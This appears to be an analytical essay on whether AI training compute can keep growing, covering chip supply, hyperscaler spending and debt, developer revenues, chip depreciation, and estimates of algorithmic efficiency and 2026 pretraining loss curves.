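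In a Fortune commentary, *AI helped save the chip industry*, Kumar (2025), a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that AI had postponed a crisis in chipmaking. Manufacturing costs were rising while performance gains shrank, and few customers outside AI wanted to pay more for chips. The most advanced features of AI processors were of little use for anything else. In his view, if AI demand fell, advanced chipmaking would become unsustainable unless the industry cut its costs, for instance by sharing research and using common standards.

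Kumar also thought AI might already be stalling, and pointed to disappointing new models and cancelled data-centre orders. That has not held up, but the argument about chipmaking doesn't depend on it. Without high-performance computing, TSMC's sales in the third quarter would have run at about $60 billion a year. TSMC typically invests around 30% of revenue, which would be $18 billion, less than the cost of the one fab planned for Texas. If those high-performance computing sales only halved, it could still invest about $37 billion a year. "Unsustainable" therefore seems too strong for anything short of a near-total collapse. New nodes would probably come less often, as they did when PC sales weakened, but existing fabs would keep producing chips, perhaps at lower prices.

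Slower improvement in chips would raise the cost of AI. The AI and chip industries' dependence on each other has strengthened the boom, and it would also make a downturn worse for both.

### Limits on size and limits on speed

Communication delays come closest to a fixed limit on training runs, because signals cannot travel faster than light. But the estimated limit, around 2 × 10^31 FLOP, is more than 5,000 times what the largest site can do in 100 days, and larger batches or better network designs might raise it. Chip manufacturing capacity also limits training runs this decade. Epoch AI estimated that even if TSMC had devoted all its capacity at 5 nm and below to AI chips from 2024 to 2030, the largest run would be between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

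Supplies of wafers, packaging, memory and electricity limit how fast computing power can grow. Companies can get more of each by paying and waiting, though the wait ranges from less than a year for packaging machines to a decade for a transmission line. Packaging capacity gives a rough estimate of growth in 2027. If it rises from 140,000 wafers a month to 200,000, and each chip is 1.41 times as fast as the year before, the combined computing power of new chips will double, compared with the recent 2.5-fold growth. It could rise faster if other packaging companies expand too. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts a sharper slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

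More money can do little to change this quickly. A developer that decides in December 2026 to buy far more computing than it had planned will mostly have to outbid other buyers until 2028, when the fabs TSMC is now starting to build begin delivering chips.

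## Whether revenue and lenders can keep paying

An AI company's money comes from its customers or from investors and lenders:

new money needed = spending − revenue

Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a year and spends $20 billion. Its revenue doubles every year, but its spending grows 2.4-fold, as the cost of training runs has.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | New money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
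| Now | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $20 billion | $48 billion | $28 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | $115 billion | $75 billion |
| 3 | $80 billion | $276 billion | $196 billion |

Spending can keep outgrowing revenue only while investors put in a larger sum each year. They may do that for some time if they expect big profits later, but not indefinitely. If the cost of a training run grew 2.4 times a year, it would rise from $1 billion to more than $1 trillion in just under eight years. That is more than the combined capital investment that nine of the world's largest cloud companies will make in 2026.

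### Nearly a trillion dollars in 2026

The market research firm TrendForce expects capital expenditure by those nine companies, five American and four Chinese, to reach $957 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, and to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027. Some of the extra money won't buy extra computing. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports forecasts that revenue from AI servers will grow by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, which implies that the average server will cost about 40% more. Newer servers do more work, which justifies part of the increase, but TrendForce also blames shortages, especially of memory.

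For years the hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies, could pay for this spending with cash from their own businesses. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow (what their businesses bring in after running costs) for the first time. They would have to cover the difference from savings, shareholders or lenders.

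He also estimates that AI infrastructure in the United States will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. By his figures, that is a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms took during their building booms, as Peck (2026) reported in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. Railways took 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, and telecoms took 1.10% from 1996 to 2003.

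The comparison is rough, partly because most of the AI figure is a forecast, while the railways and telephone networks were built. Van Nieuwerburgh says he assembled the historical figures on different bases and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The AI figure has also changed a lot since his March draft, which put it at 2.8%, and the newer version counts early spending on projects that will finish after 2032. But the five companies' $800 billion alone is about 2.5% of American GDP, so even allowing for what they spend abroad, AI investment is already close to the scale of the railways.

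### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The adjusted figure excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which cost another $2.6 billion (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). An operating loss also differs from the cash a company uses up, so OpenAI may have used up more or less than this.

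The trend is more encouraging than the loss. OpenAI's adjusted costs rose 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose 49%. If both kept growing at those quarterly rates, it would break even in about a year. But revenue is unlikely to keep growing that fast, because 49% a quarter is almost fivefold a year, and OpenAI's revenue has grown not quite threefold over the past year. If revenue grew 30% a quarter, which is nearly threefold a year, and costs still grew 24%, breaking even would take about four years. The loss would first climb to more than $40 billion a quarter.

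Whether investors would cover such losses depends on what they think OpenAI will eventually be worth. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has completed the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The $11 billion would cover about one quarter's adjusted loss. At this valuation, OpenAI could cover a year of losses at the current rate by selling new shares worth only about 3.5% of the company. If the valuation fell by 75%, it would have to sell about 14% and would probably have more trouble finding buyers.

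Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs from revenue. Its operating loss in the same quarter was $567 million, about 3% of its $17 billion in revenue. (The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so their revenues are not strictly comparable.) Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but even the slower rate compounds to 4.7-fold a year, well above the 2.4-fold annual growth in the cost of training runs.

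So revenue at both companies has recently grown faster than the cost of a training run, but it can't do so for long. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year. If that grew 2.4 times a year, it would pass $5 trillion in five years, more than 4% of today's world output. Unless AI makes the world economy much larger by then, revenue growth will slow, and spending will have to slow with it.

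The developers' accounts also show only part of the gap, because developers rent much of their computing from companies that have already paid for the chips. Peck reports an estimate by two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, that since 2024 six hyperscalers have spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI than they have earned from it. Most of the equipment they bought is new and will keep bringing in revenue, so the gap is less serious than it sounds, though how much less depends on how long the equipment lasts.

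### Chips that last three years or six

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, and each year's share is called depreciation. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, uses Microsoft as an example. If Microsoft spends about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure and half goes on computing hardware, one year's hardware costs $40 billion. Depreciation on that hardware is $13.3 billion a year over three years, or $6.7 billion a year over six. Microsoft pays the $40 billion either way, but the longer life raises its reported profit by $6.7 billion in each of the first three years.

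A single purchase oversimplifies the difference, so the table adds two cases for a company that buys $40 billion of hardware this year. In the first, its purchases have doubled every year. In the second, they have stayed at $40 billion a year for at least six years.

| Depreciation charged this year | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| On this year's purchase alone | $13.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
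| On all hardware, if purchases doubled every year | $23.3 billion | $13.1 billion |
| On all hardware, if purchases stayed level | $40 billion | $40 billion |

In the long run, the hardware's assumed life doesn't affect yearly depreciation. It matters a great deal while purchases are growing, because most of the hardware is new and most of its cost has yet to be charged. If a company that uses a six-year life stops increasing its purchases, its depreciation will still triple over the next five years, from $13.1 billion to $40 billion. By then, its yearly AI revenue must be about $27 billion higher to keep profits where they were. This is a good reason to treat the hyperscalers' current profits with caution, even if the hardware does last six years.

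Kshirsagar argued in 2025 that AI chips last only one to three years. He cited an unnamed Google engineer who thought that heat and electrical stress would wear out heavily used chips in that time. He also noted that Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100, which makes the older chip a poor buy even if it still works.

Rental prices in 2026, however, suggest that chips aren't worn out or obsolete after three years. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave saw prices for its Nvidia Ampere and Hopper chips, which date from 2020 and 2022, rise by 30–50% in one quarter. CoreWeave's chief executive reportedly expects chips the company bought four years ago to earn more in 2027 than in any year so far. But the high prices come from a shortage. If supply caught up with demand, customers would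 drop the oldest chips first, because they use the most electricity for the work they do, and six years could quickly become too long an estimate of a chip's useful life.

### Why borrowing got harder

About a third of AI capital expenditure now comes from debt, and in autumn 2026 that debt became harder to sell. New AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures that Mills (2026) cites in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said his bank was tightening credit.

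June was the year's peak, which makes the fall look steeper. Borrowers had raised $466 billion by the end of September, an average of about $52 billion a month, compared with $216 billion in all of 2025. Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause. 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* quotes the bank as saying that companies had done much of the year's borrowing early, new data centres faced political resistance and trouble getting permits, and a jump in interest rates sent some deals back for renegotiation. The bank expected more borrowing in the fourth quarter, though less than in the first half. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), though otherwise gloomy about the market, reported that the largest technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October.

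Weaker borrowers faced higher borrowing costs. CoreWeave is one of the largest neoclouds, newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, often bought with debt. In October the yield on its bonds, the return that buyers demanded, rose above 15%. But almost all of its existing debt costs about 7%, because most of the customers behind it have top credit ratings, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

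How much this hurts depends on how quickly a company repays. The table shows the yearly payment on a $1 billion loan repaid in equal instalments.

| Loan | At 7% | At 15% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, repaid over 5 years | $244 million | $298 million | 22% |
| Buildings, repaid over 15 years | $110 million | $171 million | 56% |

On a five-year chip loan, most of each payment repays principal, so doubling the interest rate raises total payments by less than a quarter. With rental prices up by 30% or more, a neocloud could absorb that increase. Higher interest rates add proportionally more to the cost of buildings and power plants, which take decades to pay off and must be in place before anyone can install a chip.

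A bigger danger for neoclouds is that their costs last longer than their income. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the computing power for shorter terms, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). If computing prices have fallen when its customers' contracts end, CoreWeave will still owe rent on the data centres.

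Oracle, a hyperscaler, has similar trouble. Banks struggled to pass on about $18 billion of loans for a data centre in New Mexico, and in September the loans were quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 商傳媒's *AI債務市場急凍* (2026). Oracle's credit rating is now one step above junk. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have far stronger ratings, and Morgan Stanley thinks higher interest rates will barely affect their plans.

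OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that they couldn't finance large data centres on their own. By renting from hyperscalers, they in effect rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. If lenders stay wary of neoclouds, developers will have fewer companies to rent from, and most of those left will be ones that build AI models themselves.

### A lower forecast and a full order book

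In November the chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030, to $923 billion. Its main reasons were that frontier developers had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter and that debt and equity had become scarcer, particularly for projects without a hyperscaler behind them. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres mattered less, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The forecast for Nvidia fell the most because many of its customers are small neoclouds.

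The new forecast implies that spending will grow by about 10% a year from 2028 to 2030. The old one implied about 21%, so SemiAnalysis already expected the boom to cool. If each dollar keeps buying 38% more computing power every year, as in the standard estimate of training costs, then 10% growth in spending means that the computing power of new chips grows about 1.5-fold a year. The world would still add more computing power each year than the year before, but growth would be much slower than the recent 2.5-fold a year.

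Forecasts like this change quickly. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 only a month earlier, from 50% growth to 60%. One quarter of slower sales is also weak evidence about 2030, and SemiAnalysis still projects higher revenue for the developers than most analysts do.

Companies that rent out computing have more customers than they can serve. CoreWeave said in November that it was "largely sold out through 2027", and its quarterly revenue was up 168% from a year earlier. Its shares rose about 31% in a week. Thoelcke reports that Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

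This doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis, because the full order books mostly concern 2026 and 2027, while the largest cuts are for 2029 and 2030. The order books are good evidence that people want the computing at today's prices, but weaker evidence that someone can pay for it in the long run, because some of the biggest customers pay with investors' money. OpenAI, which rents from both CoreWeave and Oracle, spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns.

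Some of that money also comes from the companies that sell the chips. Kshirsagar describes a circular arrangement from 2025: Nvidia invested in OpenAI, OpenAI signed contracts worth $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, and CoreWeave, about 7% owned by Nvidia, bought Nvidia's chips. Each deal may be sound, but they could all fail together. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent lent telecoms companies the money to buy their products. Dozens of those telecoms companies went bankrupt, and Lucent wrote off $3.5 billion in loans.

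The fibre-optic cable from that boom stayed useful for decades, and other companies bought it cheaply. AI chips would not last nearly as long, but they would survive a crash, and for a few years developers with cash could rent them at low prices. A collapse in funding would therefore first slow the growth of computing power. The existing stock would shrink only gradually, as chips failed or became too expensive to run.

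### Chipmakers had customers first

Chipmakers also spent heavily ahead of demand. TSMC typically reinvests 30–50% of its revenue, and the chip industry as a whole invested about a quarter of its sales in 1995. But the industry was on firmer financial ground because it was already selling processors and memory at a profit, and the next fab would make better versions for many of the same customers. When a new node disappointed, the older fabs still brought in money.

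Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are better able than OpenAI to withstand a bad year in AI, because they can pay for it with income from advertising, shopping and software. Even so, the five American hyperscalers now invest more than the cash their operations bring in. A chipmaker in that position would have been in serious trouble if its next product was late.

Moore's rule of thumb is that each extra dollar of capital should bring in an extra dollar of yearly revenue, and a forecast from the research firm Gartner puts AI well short of that. Mills reports that Gartner expects $7 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure through 2030 but no more than $3.6 trillion of related revenue in that time, or about 51 cents in total for each dollar spent. Equipment bought in 2029 will keep earning after 2030, so the final return should be higher, but it would have to be much higher to meet Moore's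 rule. Gartner also doesn't count what a company gains by using AI in its own business, for example to sell more advertising, which may be a large part of why Meta invests.

### Why an ideal planner would spend far more

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) suggests that the world is investing too little in AI. It models an economy in which AI takes over more and more kinds of work. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises economic output, and part of the extra output funds the next round of investment. In the model, a single benevolent planner sets investment to maximize the value of people's consumption, now and in the future. That planner would invest far more in AI than companies do today, because automating most work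 is so valuable that doing it sooner justifies enormous costs.

Epoch AI's researchers give several reasons not to read this as a forecast. In the main version of their model, the planner knows in advance how much compute each stage of automation will take. Real investors have to guess, and the researchers expect that uncertainty to moderate investment. An optional version of the model includes it. The planner also counts every benefit to society, whereas a company counts only what it can charge for.

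Suppose a $1 trillion investment would produce $4 trillion in benefits. The planner goes ahead. A company that expects to keep a third of the benefits, and thinks the technology has an even chance of working, expects about $670 billion back, so it turns the investment down.

The model's simplifications could also make investment look too attractive. It leaves out the supply of data and assumes that AI works through a fixed list of tasks as compute grows. It includes the cost of expanding quickly, but investors who move in steps, as Epoch AI expects in its essay on lead times, would still expand more slowly than the model implies.

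GATE is therefore of little use for predicting whether the money will arrive. If its assumptions are even roughly right, though, the economy could afford much more AI than it is buying, and doubt about the returns and who will collect them is holding investment back. Unlike companies, governments can tax the wider benefits, so a government convinced of those benefits might keep paying after private lenders had stopped.

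## How far better methods offset slower growth in compute

A developer whose budget stops growing can still train better models if its methods improve. Cleaner training data or a better network design can produce the same model from fewer operations. Researchers combine methods and hardware in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, relative to some starting date. If new methods let a developer match last year's model with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier.

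### Progress on a flat budget

A developer whose spending on its main training run stays constant gets about 38% more computing each year, according to the standard estimate of training costs. If algorithmic efficiency also rises sixfold a year (a recent estimate explained below), the developer's effective compute grows 8.3-fold a year.

| Spending on the run | Training compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Effective compute after three years | Speed of progress |
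|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.4-fold a year | × 4.2 | × 6 | × 25 | × 16,000 | 100% |
| Flat | × 1.38 | × 6 | × 8.3 | × 570 | 66% |
| Flat | × 1.38 | × 3 | × 4.1 | × 71 | 44% |
| Flat | × 1.38 | × 1 | × 1.38 | × 2.6 | 10% |

The last column uses a logarithmic scale because each tenfold increase in compute tends to bring roughly the same gain in capability. A developer with a flat budget and fast-improving methods progresses two-thirds as fast as one whose spending grows 2.4-fold each year. If its methods didn't improve, the developer with the flat budget would almost stop progressing.

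The table assumes that methods would improve just as fast if the research budget were flat too. Whether they would is the hardest part of the question, and the measured rate of improvement is also very uncertain.

### Where the estimate of sixfold a year comes from

No single benchmark covers enough years to show a long trend. GPT-2 would score zero on today's hard mathematics tests, and today's models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

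score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how much the difficulty of the benchmark's questions varies. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

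The next step separates compute from methods:

C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models. Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes within each family, so the differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. They then used k to calculate b for every model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. To match a year's gain through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as many operations.

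| Model family used to find k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The low k for Llama 3.1 gives such a high figure because it implies that compute contributed less to capability, so better methods must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

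Another result from the same work is more useful for judging a flat budget. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, so a year's progress would have taken nearly two years. The range for that estimate is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the actual pace.

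A direct experiment suggests slower improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public training recipe and public text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

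That is far below six, but Patel and Han used only published methods and runs of no more than 10^19 FLOP, ten million times smaller than a frontier run. They also left out reinforcement learning, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate includes its benefits because they measured finished models.

The large share of gains that came from data may be hard to repeat. In 2019 a typical public collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 developers could use text from the whole web, with trained filters to pick out the useful parts, so they can't expand their supply that way again. Text written by models may substitute for new web text, but Patel and Han did not test whether it works as well. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text.

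### Catching up gets cheaper faster

The sixfold estimate comes from frontier models. A company that only wants to match an existing model can wait, and the compute it needs may fall much faster. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability might fall by as much as 60-fold a year.

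A few inefficient models could produce much of that result. Suppose the first model to reach some level of performance used 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another reached it with 10^24. Methods would appear to have improved tenfold. But if a more careful developer could have reached that level with 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the first model, methods improved only about threefold. The first model to reach a level often comes from a developer that cares more about being first than about saving compute, so this error tends to overstate how much methods improved.

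Later models can also save compute by imitating earlier ones that other developers have already trained. Ho and colleagues excluded such models. When they tracked the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, they estimated an efficiency gain of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. So the compute needed to catch up probably does fall faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier, though 60-fold is a poor basis for planning. Either way, the saving doesn't help a developer trying to build a model better than any that exists.

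### The loss curves of late 2026

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Kaplan replied on December 4 with the same kind of curve for Anthropic. Developers had previously kept such numbers secret, and these are the first direct evidence of how frontier pretraining has improved.

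METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

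The change is also large in practical terms. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, equivalent to about 2.1 tokens. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732.

With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law, cutting a loss of 0.90 by 0.022 would take a 1.6-fold increase in effective compute, and cutting it by 0.156 would take a 45-fold increase. If the loss had a floor of 0.45, the two increases would be 2.7-fold and about 5,000-fold. These figures are crude, because the exponent comes from different text and much older models. But the slow period is odd with or without a floor. The compute behind the largest models was growing 4.2-fold a year across the field, so bigger runs alone should have cut OpenAI's loss faster than it fell.

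A user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has an explanation that fits this well. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the methods it had saved up and then used spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a big run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat. (A similar stock of unused methods would build up if developers agreed to limit loss, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,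 point out.)

If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent slope. METR's two lines imply an average fall of about 0.047 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, which is roughly double the old rate, while the recent slope is seven times the old rate.

Anthropic's loss curve supports that more modest reading. The figures, reported by 机器之心, come from different test text than OpenAI's, so only the trends are comparable. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, lowered it by another 0.013 to 0.237 in seven months, or 0.022 a year, barely faster than before. The speed-up shows mainly in the unreleased models, where loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. That would be 0.052 a year, but the trend is based on only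 three models. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The measurements may exaggerate OpenAI's bend. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden real progress in the early years. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the concern that recent models train on more code, so they might improve more on the test, which consists of code, than on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured loss for 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture, and found that the three agreed closely, which makes Ord's concern less serious.

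We can't tell from this how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, the curves are strong evidence that pretraining can still improve, but weak evidence that it could keep improving on a flat budget.

### Gains that do not show up in the loss

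Pretraining loss also misses much of the progress from better methods. The table shows it alongside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled form of the capability measure that Ho and colleagues devised.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
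| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's best internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed. This was 45% of the total gain from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. Kaplan attributes jumps like these to large-scale reinforcement learning.

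Ivanov estimated such gains for open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened without better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models, though the OpenAI figures point to a similar share.

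Reinforcement learning is no longer as cheap as it was at first, which limits how much it helps a developer short of money. Reasoning models also write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time these models appeared. The exception was WeirdML, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may not measure the skills that recent training has improved.

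Conversely, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but METR found no matching change in the general capability indices. In a December 5 research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use long answers. OpenAI may have improved mainly at using long answers until 2025, and mainly at predicting single tokens since. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why capability has grown more smoothly than the gains from either kind of training.

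### Whether methods need growing compute

Developers find new methods by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Kaplan, who thinks better algorithms have driven most recent progress, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If compute stopped growing, developers might also find new methods more slowly, in which case the flat-budget table would be too optimistic.

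Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modeled this problem in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They measured an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the system can complete with a given success rate. A system with a one-hour horizon at 80% reliability completes four out of five tasks that take a person an hour.

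The argument starts from the assumption that time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms. A second assumption links the two, because spending on compute also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. The third ingredient is an observation: from 2019 to 2025, both time horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates. A simplified version of the mathematics, with every growth rate counted in doublings per year, looks like this:

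growth of time horizon = s × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

growth of efficiency = r × growth of compute

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of compute

The second line assumes that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A fixed research budget then yields less and less, and efficiency rises at a constant rate only if the budget keeps growing. This happened in chipmaking, where Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. When research input and efficiency both grow at constant rates, r is the ratio between those rates, and the third line follows by substitution. Time horizon then grows in proportion to the growth of compute, and if compute stops growing, time horizon eventually stops growing too.

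An example with round numbers shows how strong this conclusion is. If time horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows 4.2-fold a year, each doubling of compute brings 0.83 doublings of time horizon. The last column gives the time needed to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours.

| Compute growth per year | Time for the horizon to double | From one hour to one month |
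|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | 7 months | 4.3 years |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 25 months | 15 years |
| None | Never | Never |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their own version to OpenAI's projection of its future compute, in which growth slows. They projected that AI would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than if the old trend continued. The delay is shorter for nearer milestones because compute has less time to fall behind.

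The historical evidence alone can't support this conclusion. Two quantities that both grow steadily for six years will look proportional whether or not one causes the other, and the paper's extra experimental evidence is limited, as its authors say. Capability growth also wasn't perfectly steady. METR's earlier work found signs that the time horizon's doubling time dropped from seven months to four in 2024, and Ho and colleagues found that capability growth nearly doubled in the same year, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Growth in training compute did not double that year. Reasoning models are the likely cause, and they show that a new idea can change the relationship between compute and capability.

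The model's largest omission, a deliberate one, is a software-only feedback loop, in which better methods produce AI systems that are better at research, and those systems find still better methods, all on the same chips. Suppose methods become twice as efficient, so that the same chips can do twice as much AI research. If that doubled effort finds improvements worth only half a doubling, the next round brings a quarter, then an eighth, and the total gain, including the first doubling, approaches two doublings. If it finds improvements worth more than a full doubling, each round is bigger than the last and progress accelerates without any new chips. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how far clever researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

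### What past innovations needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and estimated how much compute was used to develop each one. Half could have been developed with no more operations than GPT-2's training took, or with only eight H100 chips, which cost $320,000 at $40,000 each.

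Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which methods improve only as fast as compute grows. Among the innovations that did use a lot of compute, though, the compute used roughly doubled every year. That is well below the 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute for training runs, so a developer with slowly rising funds might still afford most of the research.

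A count of innovations gives a small refinement the same weight as a major breakthrough. If most of the efficiency gains came from the half that took more compute to discover, a strict limit on compute would have prevented far more of those gains than the count suggests. An innovation discovered with little compute can also take a lot of compute to verify. A technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a developer has to test it on fairly large models before risking a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

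Patel and Han add another reason why small experiments can mislead. They argue that better model designs since 2019 have been valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, rather than because they saved operations. As models and clusters grow, training tends to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research aimed to prevent this. Such methods are worth little to a developer that can't afford a larger run.

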